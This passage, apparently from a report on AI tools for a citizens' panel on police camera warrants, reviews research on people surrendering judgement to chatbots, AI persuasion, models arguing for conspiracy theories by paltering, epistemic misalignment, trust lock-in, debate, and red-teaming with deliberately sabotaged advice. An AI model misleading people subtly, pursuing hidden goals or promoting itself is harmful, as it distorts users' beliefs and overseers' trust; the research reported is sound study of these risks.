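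### What Ruth can do on Monday

On Monday, Ruth reads that her agent voted to require a judge's warrant. The conclusion is hardly hers by the tests of ownership. She can repeat the agent's reasons, but she hasn't weighed them against anything. The panel has already finished, so it is too late for her to disown the vote there. Because she didn't hear the witnesses, she would struggle to notice a bad argument. If new evidence appears next year, she will have to look up what her agent assumed.

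Ruth herself deliberates only during the interview and when she thinks about the review. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* lists seven abilities that weaken without practice. The interview may exercise self-reflection and some reasoning, but she gets no practice at listening to people who disagree with her or reaching a judgement with them.

In November 2026, a public dispute arose over how much people should leave to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, while Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly opposed this. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest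 that he favours surrendering free will, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car. Ruth's agent is hard to place in either category because its task is to take part in governing.

The organisers could make her review matter by holding the report until Monday evening and counting her agent's vote only if she confirms it. If she doesn't reply, she would be recorded as abstaining. On Sunday, before showing her the vote, they could give her the strongest arguments from each side and ask for her own answer, which would count if it differed from the agent's. They could also test the procedure on volunteers by occasionally showing them the opposite of their agent's answer. If most of them approved it, the organisers would know that a confirmation is very weak evidence of what a person thinks.

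At four minutes a question, Ruth would need one hour for all fifteen instead of 3.75 hours. If she has only twenty minutes, she could review five, starting with those where her vote could change the result or where her agent departed from what she said on Saturday. She would abstain on the other ten and have no say on them, but the panel wouldn't count a language model's guess as her opinion.

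## When people adopt the tool's answer in place of their own thinking

Ruth's agent votes for her because she is at work, so everyone on the panel knows the vote may not be what she would have decided. A panellist in the room can also give up her judgement by repeating the tool's answer as her own. Nobody else would see this, and she might not notice it herself. Researchers have measured how often people do this when working on puzzles, film quizzes and mathematics homework, and have looked for signs of it in private conversations.

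### Offloading and surrender

A panellist might use a calculator to work out what share of the cameras' alerts were false. She has chosen the calculation, knows roughly what the answer should be, and will use it in her own argument. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) contrast it with cognitive surrender, in which a person stops working on the question and adopts the AI's answer.

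In both cases someone types in a question and uses the result, but the two differ in whether she can recognize a bad result. If the calculator shows that 5 false alerts out of 50 is 40%, she will suspect that she pressed a wrong key. If a chatbot says that requiring a warrant would make the cameras useless, and she has never thought about how the police would apply for one, she has nothing to compare the claim with.

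People can lose a skill to a tool without losing their judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. The paper argues that losing a skill takes power away from people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to know what they value or to act on their values. By that standard, a panellist can safely forget how to do long division but still needs to know how to ask where a number came from.

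### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with seven puzzles in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In a puzzle of this type, a watchlist might double in size every day and fill its database on day 10, and people have to work out when the database was half full. Many people think of day 5, but the answer is day 9.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could open a chatbot beside each puzzle. Without telling them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time. People opened the chatbot for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

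The second figure overstates the harm. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that already tempt people, so some people who followed them would have made the same mistake without it. A fairer measure is the share of puzzles people solved. People without a chatbot solved 45.8%, while those with one solved 71.0% when its answers were right and 31.5% when they were wrong. The last two figures include puzzles for which people never opened the chatbot.

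People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those who worked alone. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, but people who happened to get more wrong answers from it weren't significantly less confident. This could mislead a panel, because members who know little about a question tend to listen to whoever sounds sure.

The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle, which lowered the share they solved without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. Hurried people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Time pressure didn't make people noticeably more likely to follow a wrong answer. But across the three experiments, hurried people who rejected a wrong answer were more likely to replace it with another wrong one than with the right one.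 A panel with one weekend is also short of time, so it may gain a lot from a good tool but struggle to correct the errors of a bad one.

In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they had been right. They still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42.3% of them, compared with 20.0% among people without rewards or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. A panel deciding who belongs on a watchlist can't get the same feedback, because nobody can mark its answer right or wrong.

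Shaw and Nave combined the experiments and looked at the cases in which people opened the chatbot and it was wrong. In 73.2% of these, people followed the chatbot's answer, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. In 19.7%, people rejected the answer and solved the puzzle, which counted as offloading, and in 7.1% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. Shaw and Nave inferred how people thought from what they answered, so someone who examined the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered.

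People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. Those who enjoyed difficult thinking or did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to do so. A randomly chosen panel will include both kinds of people, so some members will need more protection against this than others.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how often people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave didn't. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and people could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. If the model had been reliable, following its advice would have been sensible, and the experiments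 couldn't have distinguished that from people giving up their own judgment.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The last three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and lost nothing by declining.

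| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have led some of them to give up correct answers. In the third experiment, unpaid people with AI rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those without it. Paying people made them consult the AI less often and answer more accurately, but they still did much worse than people without AI. In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries do in search engines, and people declined to answer about as rarely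 as when they had to ask for it.

Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people give up "I don't know" as much when the AI is usually right. If they do, much of the change would be an improvement, because people would be replacing "I don't know" with correct answers. Newer models answered most of these film questions correctly. But the panel will face some questions that no model can answer. For example, the only local trial produced five mistakes in total, too few to show whether the cameras misidentify Black women more often. The right response is to say that nobody knows yet and recommend a larger test, but a panel with a fluent tool may be less likely to say so.

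### Study time and later knowledge

These experiments each lasted a few minutes. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens over years, using records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform for American schools and colleges. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, with graph problems, which are harder to hand over because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

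Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the gap between the time students spent on word problems and on graph problems changed little. Over the next eleven quarters, college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The drop was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who probably have less freedom to use chatbots.

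To check whether students had simply become quicker at word problems, the researchers looked at 12.2 million response times from a college placement test that uses the same kinds of problem. Students' time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems when the test was unsupervised, but didn't fall when it was supervised. This is hard to explain unless the unsupervised students were getting help.

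The researchers then used supervised test questions, assigned at random, to measure what students remembered. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would once have had a 70% chance of answering correctly would now have about a 64% chance, though the data are compatible with anything from about 57% to just under 70%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, so a teacher who saw only those results would think students were learning more.

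Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using AI, so they inferred its use from this pattern. Four of the five also work for McGraw Hill, the company that sells ALEKS. But experiments that controlled who had AI found similar effects. In one they cite, with about 1,000 students, access to GPT-4 improved results during mathematics practice by 48% and lowered later unaided exam scores by 17%. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a small trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers learned a task with or without AI. Those with AI didn't finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test without it. Those who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

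How people use AI may therefore matter as much as whether they use it. This gives the panel a reason to prefer a tool that explains how watchlists work over one that writes the recommendation, especially if members will have to defend or revise their advice a year later.

Experienced people can lose skills too. Shaw and Nave cite a study suggesting that doctors who get used to AI assistance during colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel, may become worse at performing them without it. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes in the clinics might explain some of the decline.

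### Handing over personal decisions

Many of the questions people bring to chatbots, unlike puzzles, have no right answer. Sharma and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or in academic research groups, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might give people a false picture of reality, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values.

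Severe cases were rare. The most common was a severe risk of a distorted picture of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Milder cases were more common, and their frequency varied by subject. The researchers found a moderate or severe risk of at least one type in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software.

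In the value-judgement cases, people typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was mistreating them. Claude gave a firm verdict, and they rarely challenged it. Other people asked for complete messages to send to partners or relatives. Some later came back and expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found such signs of harm from a message or action in only 0.018% of conversations, but this may be an undercount, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice have little reason to go back and report it.

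Another Claude model classified the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The study also can't show what people did afterward. Someone who asked Claude for a verdict might have spent the next week talking it over with friends.

Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk than to others. Developers train models partly on human approval, so this could teach a model to give verdicts when it would be better to help people reach their own. The finding might also mean that people sometimes want someone else to decide. A panellist who feels out of her depth after a long Saturday may want that, and will probably like a tool that decides for her.

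### Reliable answers and understood answers

If the tool is nearly always right, a panellist who accepts everything it recommends will hold mostly correct views, and it isn't obvious what she has lost.

Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be rational, and their first experiment shows why. If a chatbot gives the right answer with probability *p*, and people use it as they did in that experiment, the share of puzzles they solve will be

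71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) per cent.

Whenever *p* is above 0.36, this is higher than the 45.8% that people solved alone. A chatbot that is right 86% of the time, about as often as the ones in the voting test, would raise the share to 65.5%, even though people followed most of its mistakes.

Philosophers disagree about whether a belief is justified whenever it comes from a reliable source, or only if the believer has access to good reasons for it. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that a reliable source is a good way to pass on information, but that only people who grasp the reasons have knowledge in the full sense. People who adopt a tool's answer without grasping the reasons would therefore lack this knowledge, even if the tool were reliable. Similarly, a student who copies a correct proof has a justified belief that the theorem is true, but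 she couldn't adapt the proof to a slightly different theorem.

The harm grows when many people do this. If a few panellists trust the tool's analysis of the crime figures while others work through it themselves, some of the panel still understand it. But if all fifty trust the tool, nobody can spot an error or explain the advice to ministers. Hila fears the same thing on a larger scale, with reliable answers taking away people's reasons to understand their professions and their duties as citizens.

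Hila describes models as passing on information whose basis people have already established. Lack of understanding is a greater worry when AI finds a result first, because there may be no human expert to ask about it.

### When to take an expert's word

One reply is that people already take most of what they know on trust. Few patients can explain how an antibiotic works, and few passengers could check an aircraft's engines. If that trust is acceptable, trusting a reliable AI should be too.

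According to Hila, people who can't grasp the reasons for a claim should consistently assess how reliable its source is, and should hold themselves to a higher standard in subjects where they are competent. A panellist doesn't need to understand how face-matching software works, but she does need to know who tested it, whether the tester had an interest in the result and how often the tester has been wrong. Patients can rely on doctors partly because medical schools, regulators and other doctors do this kind of checking for them. So far, AI tools get less of this checking, so their users have to do more of it themselves.

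The reply works much less well for values. An independent test can measure how often the cameras are wrong, but it can't settle how many wrongful stops are acceptable for one arrest. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its judgements for theirs risks disempowering them, even if the aim is to help. A citizens' panel exists largely to find out what citizens care about, so if a panellist adopts a tool's answer on a question of values, ministers receive that answer as though it were her own view.

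People learn about their values from others. A friend may point out to a woman that she cares more about her privacy than she admits, and the woman may recognise at once that this is true. But she can check the remark against her own reactions, and people who surrender their thinking to an AI tool skip that check.

Many claims mix facts with values. An answer from the tool that the software is "accurate enough for public use" combines a claim about its error rate with a judgment about how much error people should put up with. The panellist can take the error rate from a reliable source, but she should ask for it separately so that she can decide for herself whether it is low enough.

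### Devices that make people think first

Designers have tried to prevent surrender with cognitive forcing functions, steps that interrupt people and make them think before they go on. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), a paper on students who use AI to improve their writing, argues that the aim should be selective reliance. A forcing function achieves little if it makes people reject good and bad suggestions equally often.

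| Device | What the panellist does | How it could help | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Writes her own answer before she sees the tool's | Any disagreement stands out | Most of the effort of working alone |
| List assumptions | Names something the recommendation takes for granted | She may find a premise that is false here | A few minutes per recommendation |
| Ask what would change the conclusion | Imagines that a key fact or step were different | She sees what the conclusion depends on | More mental effort, because she has to follow the consequences |
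| Delay the output | Waits before the tool shows its answer | She has time to start thinking | The wait, even if she spends it on her phone |

Asking panellists to write their own answer before they see the tool's deals most directly with the problem, because they can't then adopt the tool's answer without noticing that they have changed their minds. Participants using the Habermas Machine already spend five minutes writing an opinion before they see a draft. But people may then defend whatever they wrote. Someone who has called for a ban on the cameras may dismiss a good argument for allowing them.

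A tool can also show people how much they rely on AI without restricting them. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built a writing tool that displays how closely a person's text resembles the AI's suggestion. It might show a panellist that her recommendation is mostly the AI's wording. They tried it with only four people, who seemed to become more aware of how much they reused. But similar wording doesn't always mean that people have stopped thinking for themselves, because they can think hard about a sentence and decide to keep it.

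### Comparing the devices

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two of these devices with 214 people who reviewed AI-written work, such as a news summary and an analysis of product reviews. For each of five tasks, the AI produced a plan and a draft based on it. The researchers planted a mistake, such as a missing step, in three of the plans. Before giving their verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind the plan, a second had to say what would happen if its most important step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth just clicked a button to continue.

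People who listed assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group that only clicked the button. The data therefore support the claim that listing assumptions works better than asking what if, but not Ghosh and colleagues' stronger conclusion that it is the most effective device.

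Even that is uncertain, because the result reversed when the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks. After the adjustment, the odds of judging the work correctly were less than half as high in the group that listed assumptions as in the group that had no device. An organiser therefore shouldn't choose a device based on this experiment.

Overall mental workload didn't differ significantly between the groups. People found listing assumptions less demanding than doing both exercises, but rated the combination as more helpful, although it didn't measurably improve their judgement. Ghosh and colleagues don't report how long each exercise took. Everyone had to use the AI, so the experiment can't show whether any group did better than people working without AI.

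Earlier research had clearer results than Ghosh's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people were less likely to follow an AI's wrong recommendations when they were forced to think about them than when they were given explanations. But people found the most effective methods frustrating. Buçinca's participants judged single recommendations, whereas Ghosh's reviewed long documents, where it is easier to spend the extra thought on the wrong paragraph.

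### How much time the friction takes back

Every safeguard that keeps people thinking for themselves uses up some of the time the tool saved. If the panellists spend ten minutes writing their own answer to each of their fifteen questions before they see an advisor's recommendation, they use two and a half of their twelve hours. They would save the same amount of time over the weekend by having an AI mediator draft statements instead of a human one.

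Whether the time is well spent depends partly on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose that a share *q* of its answers are wrong, and that a device raises the share of wrong answers a person rejects by *d*. On average, she must then use the device

1 / (*q* × *d*)

times to catch one more error. Nobody has measured *d* for a panel like this one. The table borrows the improvement that Shaw and Nave got from rewards and feedback, 22.3 percentage points, and assumes that each use takes ten minutes.

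| Share of the tool's answers that are wrong | Uses per extra error caught | Time per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 1.5 hours |
| 14% | 32 | 5.3 hours |
| 2% | 224 | 37 hours |

As tools improve, friction therefore takes more time for each mistake it catches. People who have used a device two hundred times without finding an error will probably start clicking through it, and will be unprepared when the tool makes a serious error. For factual questions, the panel would do better to spend the ten minutes only on claims that could change its answer, as it does when checking the brief.

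A panel also has an advantage over the people in these experiments, who worked alone. If each of five people at a table has a 20% chance of rejecting a wrong answer, and they judge it independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one will reject it. Their judgments are unlikely to be fully independent, since they all read the same persuasive explanation. The organisers could have one table work on each question without the tool and then compare its answer with everyone else's. This would take five people's effort instead of fifty, and those five would never have seen the tool's answer.

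The calculation doesn't apply to questions of value, because there may be no error to catch. When a panellist decides how much privacy she would give up to find a missing child, spending ten minutes on her own answer first is useful even if she ends up agreeing with the tool, because she then has her own view to bring to the discussion. If five of the fifteen questions are mainly about values, answering those before consulting the tool takes fifty minutes.

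The organisers may have to insist on this, because people don't reliably prefer tools that protect their thinking. Buçinca's participants disliked the devices that worked best, and Claude's users rated conversations more highly when they risked handing over their judgement. A company competing for users has a commercial reason to leave out safeguards that users dislike, but a ministry commissioning a tool for its panel can require the ten minutes in the contract.

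## Whether the tool leads people towards the truth

A panellist who writes down her own answer first will notice when the tool disagrees, but she won't know which of them is right. Developers train models partly on human approval, so a tool may be better at convincing her than at being right, even if nobody meant to mislead her.

### Choosing the most convincing answer

Suppose a developer has a model write 12 answers to each question and keeps the one people would find most convincing. If accuracy and convincingness both follow a bell curve, this changes the average accuracy of the tool's answers by

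1.63 × *r* × *s*,

where *r* is the correlation between how convincing the answers are and how accurate they are, and *s* is the standard deviation of their accuracy. The best of 12 is typically 1.63 standard deviations above average. If *s* is 10 points and *r* is 0.3, accuracy rises by about 5 points. If *r* is zero, the answers get more convincing but no more accurate, and if *r* is −0.3, accuracy falls by about 5 points. The answers become equally convincing in all three cases, so a developer who measures only approval can't tell them apart.

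*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested something very similar. The experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 replies at each turn. With models that anyone can download and modify, this moved people's opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

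Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence had a similar effect on persuasion. They moved opinions by 10.6 points with that instruction, and by 8.3 points when the researchers told them only to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than a point. But the models were less accurate when they made more factual claims. With the instruction to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate.

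The false claims don't seem to be what convinced people. When the researchers told a model to make up facts, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A developer might be able to remove the falsehoods without making the tool less convincing, but training that rewards only persuasion won't remove them.

### Asymmetric persuasion

Persuasion is also a normal part of deliberation. The panellists will try to persuade one another all weekend, and Christiano thinks learning from other people is essential to working out what you want. But when Alice and Bob talk, they can also mislead each other by leaving things out or playing on fears. Christiano worries that this gives them both a reason to become smarter faster than they would like, or to rely on an AI they don't yet trust. They could deliberate separately, but then they would learn little from each other.

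In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests measuring "asymmetric persuasion", which is how good an AI is at persuading people of true things compared with how good it is at persuading them of anything. This determines how much a panellist can infer from the fact that a tool has convinced her. If it convinces a share *a* of people when its claim is true and a share *b* when its claim is false, then

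odds that the claim is true = odds before she heard the argument × *a*/*b*.

Suppose someone thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and the tool then convinces her of it. If the tool convinces 60% of people whether it is right or wrong, the chance is still 50%, however sure she feels. If it convinces 60% when it is right and 25% when it is wrong, the chance rises to 71%.

In 2024, Finnveden cited a test in which models seemed much better at persuading people of true things. More recent experiments have not consistently found this advantage.

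### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024, the psychologist Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that short conversations with a language model substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted. Follow-up experiments in 2025 found that the effect came mostly from facts and evidence. The conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

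Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether talking to a language model can reduce belief in a conspiracy before many facts are known. They recruited Americans who suspected a conspiracy in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Discussing the suspected conspiracy with the model lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with discussing something else, and by about 6 compared with reading a fact sheet. Almost nothing was known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on evidence and more on open questions and advice to wait for reliable information.

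It is uncertain whether the benefit carries over to later events. People who had discussed the assassination attempt on Trump with the model were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt two months later. But the follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a church.

In all these experiments, the model argued against the conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against a theory. The 3,996 American participants each chose a theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated 91% of these theories false, so the ratio in the last column roughly compares how persuasive the models were when arguing for the truth and against it.

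| Model | Change in belief after arguments against the theory | Change after arguments for it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 0.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 1.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | −11.0 | +4.6 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | 0.9 |

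A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly did not follow the instruction to argue for the theories, and the people it was supposed to convince ended up believing them 14 points less. All four companies have since released newer models, so the wide variation in scores now matters more than the individual scores.

Telling GPT-4o to use only true claims cut the share of false claims it made for the theories from 23% to 6%. In about 15% of those conversations it didn't argue for the theory, often because it ended up arguing against it while presenting the facts. When it did argue for a theory, it was still somewhat persuasive, partly because it chose true statements that gave a false impression, which researchers call paltering. A tool could do the same with the true crime figures from Croydon by letting the panel conclude that the cameras caused the fall, and checking each sentence would not reveal the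 problem.

The participants didn't notice it either. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the theories slightly higher than the arguments against them, and thought the model about equally unbiased in both cases. Truth did have one advantage, in that 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

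### Whether people moved by facts have deliberated

The amount of evidence people see strongly affects whether they change their minds, whatever its quality, so people who are persuaded by evidence may not be deliberating well, even if they seem to be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) links AI's advantage over expert human persuaders to the number of checkable claims it makes. When the researchers limited how much information the AI could deliver, it was no more persuasive than the humans. Human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive.

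If a tool makes 25 claims in nine minutes, a panellist has about 22 seconds for each. Checking them all at five minutes each would take her more than two hours, so she has to take most of them on trust. If some are false, she may reason well from them and still move away from the truth. So her experience may be much the same as that of someone who moves towards it, and she may have thought just as hard.

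Reflective endorsement is a better test because it measures whether people keep a view after learning more. After the misleading conversations in the first experiment, a second conversation corrected the false claims, and belief in the theories fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues also had a model correct any errors in the conversations that had argued against the theories, and the shift towards the truth mostly lasted.

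This evidence is encouraging but incomplete, because nobody tested what happens when a new misleading argument for a theory follows an honest argument against it. The corrections may have worked partly because they came last. People outside an experiment also rarely get a correction within minutes. The panel's organisers could arrange something similar by having the tool argue the opposite case before each important vote, which would take about as long as the first conversation.

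### Answers that nobody can check

Corrections work when someone knows which claims are false. If a tool persuades the panel that police should need a warrant, no fact-checker can say whether it led them to the right answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) studied questions like this and couldn't measure how often the judges were right, but it found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured. If this also applies to advice, a tool used by many panels could draw them all towards the views it happened to acquire in training.

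Forethought uses the term epistemic misalignment for tools that steer people away from the truth without anyone noticing. This can happen without any AI seeking power, because developers may train a tool on something that only resembles truth, such as whether an explanation feels satisfying. In Forethought's most serious example, people who trusted a misaligned tool might hand control of the future to AI systems that aren't conscious, or mistreat ones that are. Having other AI systems judge the tool's answers may not help, because the judges could pass on their own subtle errors to each new tool they help train.

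Trust lock-in would make such errors harder to correct. A popular tool might recommend itself and criticise its rivals because that suits the company selling it, or someone might design it to look neutral while promoting their own agenda. The conspiracy experiments suggest how this trust could build up. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, and in the first experiment, trust in AI rose slightly more after the misleading conversations than after the honest ones. But frequent AI users were harder to persuade, and experiments with a single conversation can't show which effect would be stronger over several years.

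Forethought doesn't think careful developers should hold back for fear of trust lock-in. Some tool will be first whatever they do, and if they wait, it may be a worse one.

### Dai's objection about slow feedback

Wei Dai's 2026 objection applies to most work on AI for epistemics. He finds AI surprisingly unhelpful outside fields such as mathematics and coding, even though it already thinks faster and more cheaply than people and knows more than any one person. For example, he can't give it a paper from an unfamiliar field and trust its judgement on whether the conclusions are reasonable. He thinks this is because AI improves fastest where feedback is quick and easy to get, unlike in philosophy, long-range strategy or even economics.

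Dai counts manipulating people among the fields with quick feedback. Hackenburg's reward model, for example, learned from changes of opinion that the researchers could measure within minutes, whereas finding out whether a new opinion was wise might take decades. If Dai is right, AI will get better at changing people's minds before it gets better at working out what they should believe.

One person replied that language models reason less well in general because they are still poor at metacognition, and that this is improving as developers try several fixes. Separately, Dai asked whether anyone could improve AI's judgement where data is scarce without also making it more capable in general. Goldhaber replied that this would take either AI that learns from less data, a large investment in collecting examples of good reasoning about questions without clear answers, or elaborate systems built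 around existing models, such as structured debates, to get better reasoning out of them.

Current evidence mostly supports Dai's description. METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while their performance on software tasks rose quickly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) likewise describes creative writing and the design of scientific experiments as lagging behind fields with checkable answers.

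The best evidence against his view comes from forecasting. In Metaculus's tournaments, AI forecasters nearly caught up with professional forecasters in a little over a year, even on messy subjects such as politics. So slow feedback may still be useful if there is enough of it. But a theory of privacy may never get the kind of answer that every forecasting question eventually gets.

The reply about metacognition has less support so far. Epoch found in November that leading models preferred their own output to better human work, so the weakness remains, and neither side gave a figure for how fast it is shrinking. Dai hopes that the current way of training AI will reach its limits, and that whatever replaces it will reason at least as well as people do where feedback is scarce.

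### Using forecasts to learn which arguments to trust

Finnveden proposes using questions that will soon have answers to learn how to reason about questions that won't. AI can learn to predict tomorrow's news from huge numbers of examples, but it may do so with rules of thumb that nobody can explain. For events more than a year away, AI has almost nothing to learn from, so people have to judge the reasoning themselves. They could use events one to twelve months away to test which ways of reasoning work.

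Researchers would tell several AI systems to forecast the same events using different kinds of argument. One might reason from similar past cases, another from expert opinion and a third from causes and effects. The researchers would check that each system had used its assigned method and score the forecasts after the events. They would then turn what worked best into rules people can understand, such as "be wary of analogies", and teach those rules to people and models. For the panel, the systems might forecast how many people the police will stop by mistake in the next six months.

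Researchers would need about 1,500 separate questions per method to have a good chance of telling a method that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 55% of the time. The largest Metaculus tournament described earlier had 297. AI could write and mark the extra questions, as Finnveden suggests. He would also like models trained on nothing from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years, so that researchers could test long-range forecasts on events that have already happened. Keeping out later information is hard, partly because websites update old articles in ways that reveal what happened afterwards.

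If an AI system in Finnveden's laboratory copied human forecasts, researchers would credit an argument with a success that came from the copied forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends measuring how much a system improves on the human forecasts.

Forecasts can test the factual side of a moral argument. If a panellist opposes warrants because she expects arrests to halve, a trial of the policy could prove her wrong, but it couldn't show whether privacy is worth a given number of missed arrests. A method may also work well for forecasts and badly in ethics, or the reverse. Analogies might turn out to be poor guides to crime figures, but comparing similar cases is one of the main ways people work out whether a rule is fair.

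### Trying to mislead people on purpose

Once people are using AI advice to make forecasts, a red team (a group that plays the attacker) could try to make that advice as subtly misleading as possible. Finnveden would then check whether the forecasters notice. If they don't, and make terrible forecasts as a result, he thinks we should assume that an AI with hidden goals could mislead them too, including about the more distant future.

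The panel's organisers could run a small version of this test before the weekend. They would give volunteers the evidence from an old police trial whose result the volunteers don't know. Half would get the normal tool and half a sabotaged one, and everyone would predict the result. The conspiracy experiments suggest that the sabotage would often work. If it failed, the organisers would learn only that this red team couldn't fool these volunteers, and a more capable attacker might still succeed.

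A red team can also test moral advice, because the team doesn't need to know the right answer. It could use the tool to lead one group of volunteers towards supporting a warrant requirement and a similar group towards opposing it. If it succeeds equally well with both, the *a*/*b* ratio is probably close to 1, and the panel should give little weight to how convincing people find the tool's arguments. The test wouldn't show which group had reached the better conclusion.

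### Two AIs and a human judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. They hoped that each system would expose the other's errors, and that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

In early experiments, short debates didn't help judges answer questions about a text they couldn't fully see. Later debates helped when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, but less consistently when everyone had the same information. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. The benefit was greatest for people who already held mainstream beliefs.

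Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar developments in science and technology. Each person had to choose between a true statement and a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each making three contributions of up to 100 words.

| What people did | Correct before | Correct after |
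|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI adviser, who argued for one of the answers | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then voted as a group, with confident members counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

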